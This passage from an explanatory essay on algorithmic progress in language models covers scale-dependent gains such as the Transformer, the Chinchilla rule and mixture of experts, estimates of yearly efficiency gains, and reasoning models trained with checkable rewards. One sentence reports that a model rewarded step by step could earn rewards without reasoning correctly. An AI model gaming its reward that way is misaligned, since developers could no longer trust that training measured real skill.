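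The comparison may favor the xLSTM. The texts were 8,192 tokens long, which makes attention require a lot of computation, the Transformers followed the 2023 design of Meta's Llama 2, and some of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM. The xLSTM also uses the Transformer's feed-forward layers. Still, the result suggests that the Transformer was one of several designs that scale well, and that the LSTM of 2017 was an unusually weak baseline. If so, the gain of 77 measures how much better the Transformer was than what people had at the time, not how much the world would have lost without Vaswani's team, because someone might have found another good design a few years later.

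### The Chinchilla correction

A second gain that grew with scale came from fixing a mistake. The compute for a training run is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore have a larger model or a longer text, but not both. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on the model. Under their rule, ten times the compute meant 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each, with roughly 22 tokens for every parameter. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that the DeepMind team trained to demonstrate it.

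Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules. The last column, calculated from these formulas, shows how many times more compute Kaplan's mistaken rule used than the best split would have needed for the same loss.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Tokens per parameter | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.27 billion | 6.2 billion | 23 | 1.0 |
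| 10^21 | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion | 40 billion | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 222 billion | 75 billion | 0.3 | 7.3 |

At 10^19 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives almost exactly the right ratio of model size to training data. At 10^23 FLOP, it gives a model that is far too large and trained on far too little text. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's experiments and two technical choices. His team had not counted the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which are a large share of a small model, and had used the same warm-up period for every run, whatever its length.

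Hoffmann's team corrected this without any new mathematics, but they needed runs large enough for the two rules to differ. Someone working at 10^19 FLOP would have had no reason to suspect a problem and would have gained nothing from the fix.

### How one discovery can look like steady invention

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the total gain over the LSTM at the compute of notable models in 2023. The switch to the Transformer, trained under Kaplan's rule, contributed a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction contributed 3.7 and everything else about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms:

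(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 = (2.547 + 0.568) / 3.526 = 0.88

The total of 3,360 is nearly twelve doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes account for more than ten of them, or 88%. The remaining factor of 2.6 is about the product of the 1.33 for later refinements and a factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for mixture of experts, a technique described below. Ho's 22,000 is about 6.5 times their total, and better training data and many small inventions might explain the difference.

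The factor for the Transformer rose from 77 in 2017 to 352 in 2023, though the Transformer was invented only once. A hypothetical example shows how this rise can mislead. Suppose someone discovers a method in year 0, and nobody discovers anything afterwards. The method's gain is 10 at 10^18 FLOP and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and the largest training run grows tenfold each year.

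| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Gain over the old method | Gain over the year-0 method | Gain over the old method for a lab that stays at 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 10^19 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 10^20 | 40 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 10^21 | 80 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 10^22 | 160 | 1 | 10 |

All the inventing happened in year 0 and later gains came only from spending, yet comparing each year's best model with the old method would suggest that algorithms become twice as efficient every year. The real figures show a similar effect. In Gundlach's example of how the reference matters, the same series of Transformers gains 63% a year when compared with an LSTM and 0% when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

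*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, calculates the equivalent of the last column from an earlier version of Gundlach's figures. At the compute of the leading models, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, and nearly all of that came from the Transformer.

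### Techniques that fail in small tests

If gains grow with compute, some techniques should look useless in a small experiment. Foley and colleagues tested this on reduced versions of GPT-2, and Henry Josephson of the team reported the first results in Epoch AI's newsletter in May 2025. The team expected three techniques to work at any scale: layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on existing chips. Together they gave a gain of 3.5 on a model of about 165 million parameters. Techniques that the team expected to need scale did nothing or made the model worse.

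A later version of the paper reports runs at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention, in which parts of the attention step share their keys and values, had a gain of 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger one. A gain below 1 means that the technique wasted compute. Sparse attention, which skips most of the comparisons between tokens, went from 0.52 to 0.96. Both gains rose with size, as predicted, but stayed below 1, so the experiment doesn't show either technique helping at any size.

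The techniques that were supposed to work everywhere helped less in the larger model, where their combined gain was 1.8, compared with 3.5 in the smaller one. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two model sizes and from training runs that stopped well before the models had finished learning. Still, it is a reason to be careful about assuming that any gain measured in a small model will stay the same in a larger one.

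There is much better evidence for *mixture of experts*, which many leading models now use. The designer replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then hold far more parameters without doing more calculation per token. (A "dense" model, by contrast, uses all its parameters on every token.)

Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) did more than 2,000 training runs for *Slicing and Dicing*. In models that used 10 or 20 million parameters per token, no mixture-of-experts configuration they tried beat a dense model. At 50 million and above, even the worst configurations often beat the dense model. When they trained the small models on 5 to 20 times more text, the results resembled those of the 50-million-parameter models, so the threshold seems to depend more on total compute than on model size.

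Above that threshold the advantage keeps growing. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token. It took about a seventh of the compute to match a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, had estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a gain of over 40-fold beyond 10^25.

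These estimates are far apart, and an earlier study by Clark and colleagues in 2022 found that the advantage shrinks as models grow. Krajewski and colleagues explain that Clark's team trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little data for the largest ones. The long-run advantage is still uncertain in theory. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds that adding experts can mainly change the constant in the scaling law rather than the exponent, in which case the gain would stop growing.

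Forethought points out that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated their case by treating mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain. Using Tian's figure of 7 instead raises the total gain from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%. Tian's figure is probably too high for 2023, because the better mixture-of-experts designs were only just appearing.

### How well the result holds up

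Gundlach's experiments were very small. The final set took three days on eight V100 chips, and the largest runs used about 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues assume about 10^22 FLOP for 2023, so the factor of 352 depends on extending two fitted lines across five orders of magnitude.

They tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The share from scale-dependent changes varied much less. If everything else still contributes 2.6, that share is about 85% at the low end and 91% at the high end. Similarly, the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gave a total of 6,930 and a share close to 90%, and their revision in November 2026 halved the total but barely changed the share.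 The exact multiples are therefore not very reliable, but the claim that a few scale-dependent changes dominate looks fairly safe.

A more serious worry is that the LSTM may have been trained poorly. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope, and the success of the xLSTM makes this more plausible.

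The choice of techniques also biases the result, because researchers study the techniques that leading developers use, and those developers keep the ones that work on very large models. The sample would therefore leave out techniques that helped only small models, as well as techniques that needed scale but were never tried on large models.

All of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Much of the recent progress has come from training after that stage, and no one has worked out how its gains change with compute. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards also depends on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before a developer can reward it. But it calls the question deeply uncertain.

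### What a small group could do with such a discovery

A group with little compute could have invented the Transformer, but it would have been much less likely to discover the Chinchilla rule, and might well have tried mixture of experts and given up. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who proposed the compute-equivalent gain, objects that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is more than most independent researchers can get.

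Scaling also makes a method like the Transformer easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented it by 2026. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so somebody would soon notice. On this view, the largest developers both benefit most from scale-dependent techniques and are the most likely to discover them.

None of this keeps small groups away from powerful systems permanently, because the amount of compute that counts as small keeps rising. Ten H100s running for 23 days can do about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 in Gundlach's reconstruction. A group with that much compute today would get the full benefit of the Transformer that such a model got. A company with 1,000 times as much compute would still be ahead, and if the fitted curves hold, its gain from using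 the Transformer instead of the LSTM would be about 14 times as large.

Byrnes can fairly object that all of these techniques belong to systems that learn from huge amounts of text, whereas his argument is about a method that wouldn't need the text. The Transformer example doesn't refute this objection, but it does show that a cheap discovery can bring an immediate and large gain without giving its discoverers anything dangerous. If Vaswani's team had kept the design secret in 2017, they would have had the world's best translation program but would have needed about 100,000 times more compute to turn it into GPT-3.

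## Retraining GPT-2 for $73: what yearly efficiency gains consist of

The Transformer was a single discovery, but people usually quote *software progress* as a yearly rate. It is the yearly reduction in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, through better algorithms or data. A rate of, say, threefold a year suggests a steady supply of new techniques. GPT-2 is a good test of whether that supply exists, because programmers have retrained it ever more cheaply since 2019 and published their methods.

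In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who helped to found OpenAI, announced that nanochat, his open program for training small language models, had overtaken GPT-2. As Willison (2026) quotes him, the run took 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips and cost about $73. The comparison uses CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. At the 2019 price of $8 an hour for each, that comes to

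32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

So the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year.

### Where the factor of 600 came from

In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy attributes the lower cost of retraining GPT-2 to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guessed how much each contributed. The third column divides the credit in proportion to the logarithms of his factors.

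| Source of the saving | Byrnes's factor | Share of the total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% | Measured price trend |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% | Guess, informed by Gundlach's experiments |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | 14% | Guess |
| Better training data | 8 | 33% | Guess |

Hardware is the only one of the four factors that rests on measurement. Byrnes takes it from Epoch AI's finding that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of 6.3 over seven years. Comparing the chips gives about the same result. A TPU v3 performed 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour, and an H100 performs about 1,000 trillion for the $3 an hour that nanochat's bill implies, so a dollar buys about 6.3 times as much computation. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Hans Gundlach, 2026) gives a factor of 11, but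 it uses a peak speed for the H100 that is about twice the peak for ordinary 16-bit training.

The other three factors multiply to 100, and Byrnes had little evidence for how to divide that up. He thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm, leaving aside the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. Better use of the chips includes faster attention code and less precise arithmetic, and its gains are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. The 8 for data is the remainder after the other factors. It is plausible because GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learns from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages chosen for their educational value. Byrnes says that he has never trained an LLM and did not check the split in detail.

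Gundlach's evidence suggests that Byrnes underestimates how much the learning algorithm contributes. Since 2024, programmers have competed in the NanoGPT speedrun to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100s. The data and model size are fixed, so only better algorithms and better use of the chips can speed up training. Contestants now train the model about 30 times faster than the GPT-2-style starting code did. Gundlach treats this speedup as a stand-in for progress between 2019 and 2026, which works out to about 1.6x a year. Almost all of it came from needing fewer operations. Better use of the chips added only about 10%, probably because the starting code was already fast.

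Karpathy took many of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun. If the speedrun's full 30-fold gain carried over, data and better use of the chips would together account for a factor of only about 3. Some of it probably didn't, because contestants tune their methods to one small model, and the competition's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger ones. So the factor for learning algorithms is probably between 5, Byrnes's figure, and 30.

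Most of these improvements are small. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that each further 1% gain in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Doubling efficiency takes 70 such gains, which would cost about $175,000 if they don't get harder to find.

### Drawing lines and fitting equations

GPT-2 is one small model, so researchers estimate a general rate from the whole record of published models. They count any improvement that extra compute does not explain as software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain. A residual also includes every error in measuring the factors that were accounted for.

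In an Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho describes two ways to calculate yearly efficiency gains. In the simpler one, a researcher picks a test score, finds the first model that reached it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models shows how fast the required compute is falling.

Few models usually qualify, so one unusual model can greatly change the slope of the line. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. The result also depends on which developers are included. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. They found that the compute needed to score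 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small ones were included.

The other way is to fit an equation to all the models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a single scale of capability using 38 tests, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The averages were k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, so the yearly gain was

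exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer is 4 with k from Llama 2 alone and 20 with k from Llama 3.1. If compute seems to help less, the equation attributes more of the improvement to software.

An equation like this usually assumes that every developer has equally good software on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers with better methods may collect less data because they are already ahead, or may be the ones with the most data. In either case, the equation doesn't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more data. In simulations where software improved by 45% a year, Whitfill's estimates ranged from 16.5% to 93%, depending on which pattern held.

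Whitfill also found a sign that the bias is large. In controlled experiments, the exponent for data, which measures how quickly more text lowers the loss, is about 0.37. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study behind the usual threefold figure, estimated 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the estimated rate could be nine times too high. This correction applies to the exponential growth rate, so if it held for the whole estimate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to 3^(1/9), or about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the exponents could differ for other reasons, such as the size of the models.

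Mertens and colleagues avoided part of the problem by allowing efficiency to vary by developer. They found that progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of their period, or about 3.5x a year measured from the middle of each part. The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

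Some faults affect both methods. Many developers don't publish their training compute, especially for the stages after pretraining. Distillation inflates the estimates. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The Rosetta Stone study excluded distilled models, but developers don't always say which models they have distilled. Developers also train models on material that resembles the tests, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Ho guesses that this inflates the estimates only slightly, because models do apply what they learn to other tasks.

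### Estimates from 1.6x to 20x a year

The 2024 study found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. Its first version gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The version published at the NeurIPS conference gave a wider range of 2 to 22 months, or 64x to 1.5x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes the narrower range, as 2x to 6x a year.

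Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also arrived at 3x. They assume that spending on compute drives better algorithms, so in their model software progress slows when compute growth does. Aaron Scher, whose work Ho summarises, fitted trend lines to more recent models and got a median of 16x. Ho's own best guess, which includes gains from training after pretraining, is 10x, though he says it might change from one day to the next.

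Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year. He says that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", many of them around 1.2x and a few around 10x. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. The company buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and that share drops to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company could call that a gain of 1.5x, but anyone who had already counted the new chips as doing useful work 60% of the time would be counting the gain twice. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei includes, and he admits that Amodei knows far more about training LLMs.

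| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | Fitted equation | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | Fitted equation | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | Fitted equation | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | Lines | 16x (best guess 20x) | 2x to 200x |
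| Ho's 2026 essay | All training | Judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| Amodei | One company's experience | Judgement | 4x | None given |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | Speedrun records | 1.6x | None given |

The figures that agree don't necessarily support each other. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also reports a threefold yearly gain, but for the cost of running models. Byrnes thinks this gain comes mostly from distilling large models into small ones.

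Still, a rate close to 1x a year can't easily explain the whole record. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard knowledge test, from which Ho estimates a gain of 2x to 5x a year. Overall software progress, including better data, seems to be several-fold a year, and the evidence doesn't support a more exact number.

The yearly rate of efficiency gains matters a great deal for who can train a dangerous model. At 10x a year, a developer with a thousandth of the compute a capability requires today could reach it in three years. At 3x it would take a little over six years, and at 1.6x almost 15. Nanochat gave nobody a new capability, because OpenAI had published GPT-2's parameters in 2019. Cheaper training widens access to a capability only when the original developer has kept its model closed.

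### Is most of it better data?

Gundlach's 1.6x estimate excludes improvements in data, which could account for much of the gap between it and the higher estimates. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is hard to attribute to the changes in architecture. He thinks the explanation is a mixture of better data and methods that help more at larger scales.

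Beren Millidge (2025) goes further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but is vastly more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger dataset with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it similar to test questions. Millidge argues from experience and offers little detailed evidence, but suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

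Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a small version of this experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain (1.51x a year), while switching recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24x a year). Changing both gave a gain of about 15-fold (1.57x a year), much less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains.

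This is the most direct evidence for Millidge's view, but it comes from very small models. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting text helps small models most, because they have less capacity to absorb low-quality text. They also point out that many changes to models are meant to keep enormous training runs from breaking down, so they don't help in a small run. On the other hand, Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or expert-written material, so they may have missed some of the most valuable data.

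Gundlach doubts that most of the progress came from better data, and suspects that much of it came from using data better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small collection of text ten times or more. When Karpathy retrained the model in 2024, for $672, he used a much larger collection and trained on it once. He matched GPT-2 on one common-sense test with under 30 billion tokens, compared with roughly 100 billion for the original. Some of that saving came from not repeating text. Gundlach guesses that better text, in the same quantity, gave only a 2x to 4x gain. For specialised tests such as advanced mathematics, Gundlach finds Millidge's view more convincing.

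The answer affects the risk because data improves in a different way from algorithms. A new learning algorithm may be a single idea that fits in a short paper, whereas data has to be improved one skill at a time. Companies pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and programmers to build copies of websites where models can practise. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, at around $1 billion each. This work is expensive and gradual, and favours rich companies. Millidge doubts that it could suddenly produce superintelligence, and thinks the need for so much of it suggests that current systems lack some core ability to learn.

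But data can still spread fast once somebody has made it. FineWeb-Edu is free, so anyone who runs nanochat benefits from other people's filtering. The work may also get faster. Patel and Han relay Greenblatt's point that AI systems could take over much of it, since a researcher can test a new filter just by training a model on the result.

### How much new techniques can take credit for

At GPT-2's scale, new learning techniques account for between a third and three-fifths of software progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes's split of the nanochat saving gives about a third after excluding hardware, as does Patel and Han's experiment. Gundlach's figures give 60%, because the speedrun's 30-fold gain becomes about 300-fold when data is included. The real share is somewhat higher, because some data gains come from new techniques, such as better ways of filtering text, but nobody has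 separated these from the gains that come from buying more worked examples.

Byrnes cares about this because he wants to predict how quickly developers would perfect a brain-like method, not to forecast LLMs. If researchers made the learning algorithm less than 10 times more efficient after 2018, they must have been close to the best version soon after they had the basic idea, and he would expect the same of a brain-like method. The speedrun's 30-fold gain on an old design suggests that there was more left to find, which is closer to what Greenblatt expects. But at METR's price of $2,500 for each 1%, a 30-fold improvement would cost about $850,000 in labour, or a few person-years, which is well within Byrnes's forecast of 0 to 30 person-years. The contestants could draw on years of published research, though, and the first people to work on a new method would have much less to borrow.

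For the most capable models, new techniques matter less relative to compute. On a logarithmic scale, a yearly gain of 1.24x is 13% as large as the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute, and a gain of 1.6x is 29% as large. These gains were measured at small scale, and a technique whose benefit grows with scale would add to them. Similarly, using a different method, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. In image recognition, by contrast, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found algorithms about as important as compute.

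The estimate by Mertens and colleagues probably overstates compute's contribution slightly. They put the rise in the top models' training compute at nearly 5,000-fold, from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed around 4 × 10^27, which seems too high for a period when the largest runs were just passing 10^26. But even a 500-fold rise would be about three times as large, on a log scale, as the 7.5-fold gain from shared software progress.

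Like the scaling experiments on the Transformer, this evidence is mostly about pretraining. GPT-4.5, the last frontier model that Mertens and colleagues analysed, was not a reasoning model, and neither the speedrun nor Patel and Han's experiment included reinforcement learning. Ho thinks there is too little public data on the compute used after pretraining to estimate a trend. New techniques could therefore account for a much larger share of efficiency gains in later training, even if their share in pretraining is low.

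## Reasoning models: a new training method that spread within months

The training that follows pretraining has probably produced the most important new technique since the Transformer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI did not publish how it trained them. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training in detail. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's full o1 on mathematics and programming.

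### How checked answers teach a model to reason

DeepSeek used *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. Each round of training had four steps.

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, with the reasoning first and the answer last.
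2. A program checked the answers, by comparing a number with the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. A correct attempt earned 1 and a wrong one 0. (A second reward kept the reasoning and the answer in the right places.)
3. The program compared each attempt with the others at the same question.
4. Training adjusted the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Two limits kept the model from changing too much at once.

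The comparison in the third step uses the formula

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each of them scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87, so rare successes count for more.

The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning. Yet over 10,400 rounds of training, the model, called R1-Zero, went from solving 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, to solving 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer. Words like "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and "wait", which the model had almost never used in its reasoning, became frequent after about round 8,000. DeepSeek may have caused part of that last change by doubling the length limit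 at round 8,200, when both answer length and accuracy jumped.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand tidied examples of reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 selected answers and finished with a round that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the checkable rewards have to come first because the reasoning skill is fragile at that stage.

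### What thinking time adds

A Transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it does more calculation when it writes a longer answer. It can also use what it has already written, so it can write down a partial result, check it, and go back if it was wrong.

Guo and colleagues tested R1 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote an average of 711 tokens.

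Extra tokens do much less for a model that hasn't learned to use them. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The attempts were separate, so none could correct another.

When a model gains capability by thinking for longer, someone has to pay for that thinking every time the model is used. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore sees reasoning training mainly as a way to make large amounts of thinking worth paying for, while many people describe it as a cheap way to train a smarter model. The difference matters for access because a smarter model helps everyone who has a copy, but one that needs a lot of thinking is most useful to those who can afford to run it for longer.

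### The ideas that came before o1

Researchers had published most of the method's parts before o1 appeared. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to pick the best of many attempted solutions. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues found that models did better at arithmetic when the prompt contained worked steps, and Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" was enough. The same year Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, which trains a model on its own chains of reasoning that reached the right answer. STaR is close to DeepSeek's method, except that the model learns only from its successes. DeepSeek published the formula for comparing attempts in February 2024, seven months before o1.

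Some more elaborate methods turned out to be unnecessary. Several groups had tried to reward each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried this too, but found that steps were hard to define and harder to check, and that the model could easily earn rewards without reasoning correctly. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaZero's, but there are far more possible next tokens than chess moves, and the search got stuck.

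This history fits Greenblatt's view of new methods better than Byrnes's. A crude form of the method existed two and a half years before the strong one and was already somewhat useful, but it isn't obvious that anyone could have predicted the later gain from it. Chains of reasoning help large models more than small ones, so the idea looked more promising each time companies trained a bigger model, which may be why it took off in 2024 rather than 2022.

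### A gain of about ten times, on some tasks

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. The gains were of the same order on two sets of competition mathematics problems. They were also of the same order for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though those estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

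At the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute, a tenfold gain is worth

log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years

of scaling, or about 17 months.

The estimate is rough, and a cruder calculation gives a much larger number. Epoch AI has found that scores on GPQA Diamond rise about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 22 points on that test, which would imply a gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(22/12), or nearly 70. Ho and Berg also had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built on. And their curve includes other improvements in the GPT series as if they were effects of compute, which would make the gain from reasoning look too small.

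One attempt to separate the effect of the training from that of the thinking time used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking switched off. Each seemed to account for about half the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would be roughly a threefold gain from training multiplied by a threefold gain from thinking. The gain from thinking takes more computation, since extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

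The gain also depends on the task. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI tracks. They were hardly better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Ho and Berg suspect that this is because such answers are harder to check than arithmetic, but they note exceptions and say it's hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given test. Most tests have short, checkable answers, so they probably make reasoning look more useful than it is in ordinary work.

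### One jump, or a faster climb?

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models show both a one-off jump in capability and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one score, Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If a company discovered a new method but never scaled it up, capability would jump once and then rise at the old rate.

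The second figure makes the acceleration look larger than it was. Companies had moved their best work to reasoning models, so other models no longer showed how fast AI would have improved without the new method. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, an earlier analysis, compared periods instead and found that progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1, though that date may be imprecise. METR's time horizons, a separate measure, began growing 40% faster around October. One of the four measures in the later study, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code.

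Within a few months, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies did far more reinforcement learning and spent more compute on each answer. The first change looks like the new technique. The other two are mostly scaling, although companies have surely improved the method since 2024 without saying how. GPT-5 reflects both technique and scaling, since OpenAI built it by putting more post-training into a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

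So the discovery probably accounts for most of the initial jump, and scaling for much of the steeper climb. That climb might not have lasted. In early 2025, people at OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly for only another year or two before they ran out of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). But in November 2026 Epoch AI still put the climb at 14 points a year.

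### Whether it works on small models

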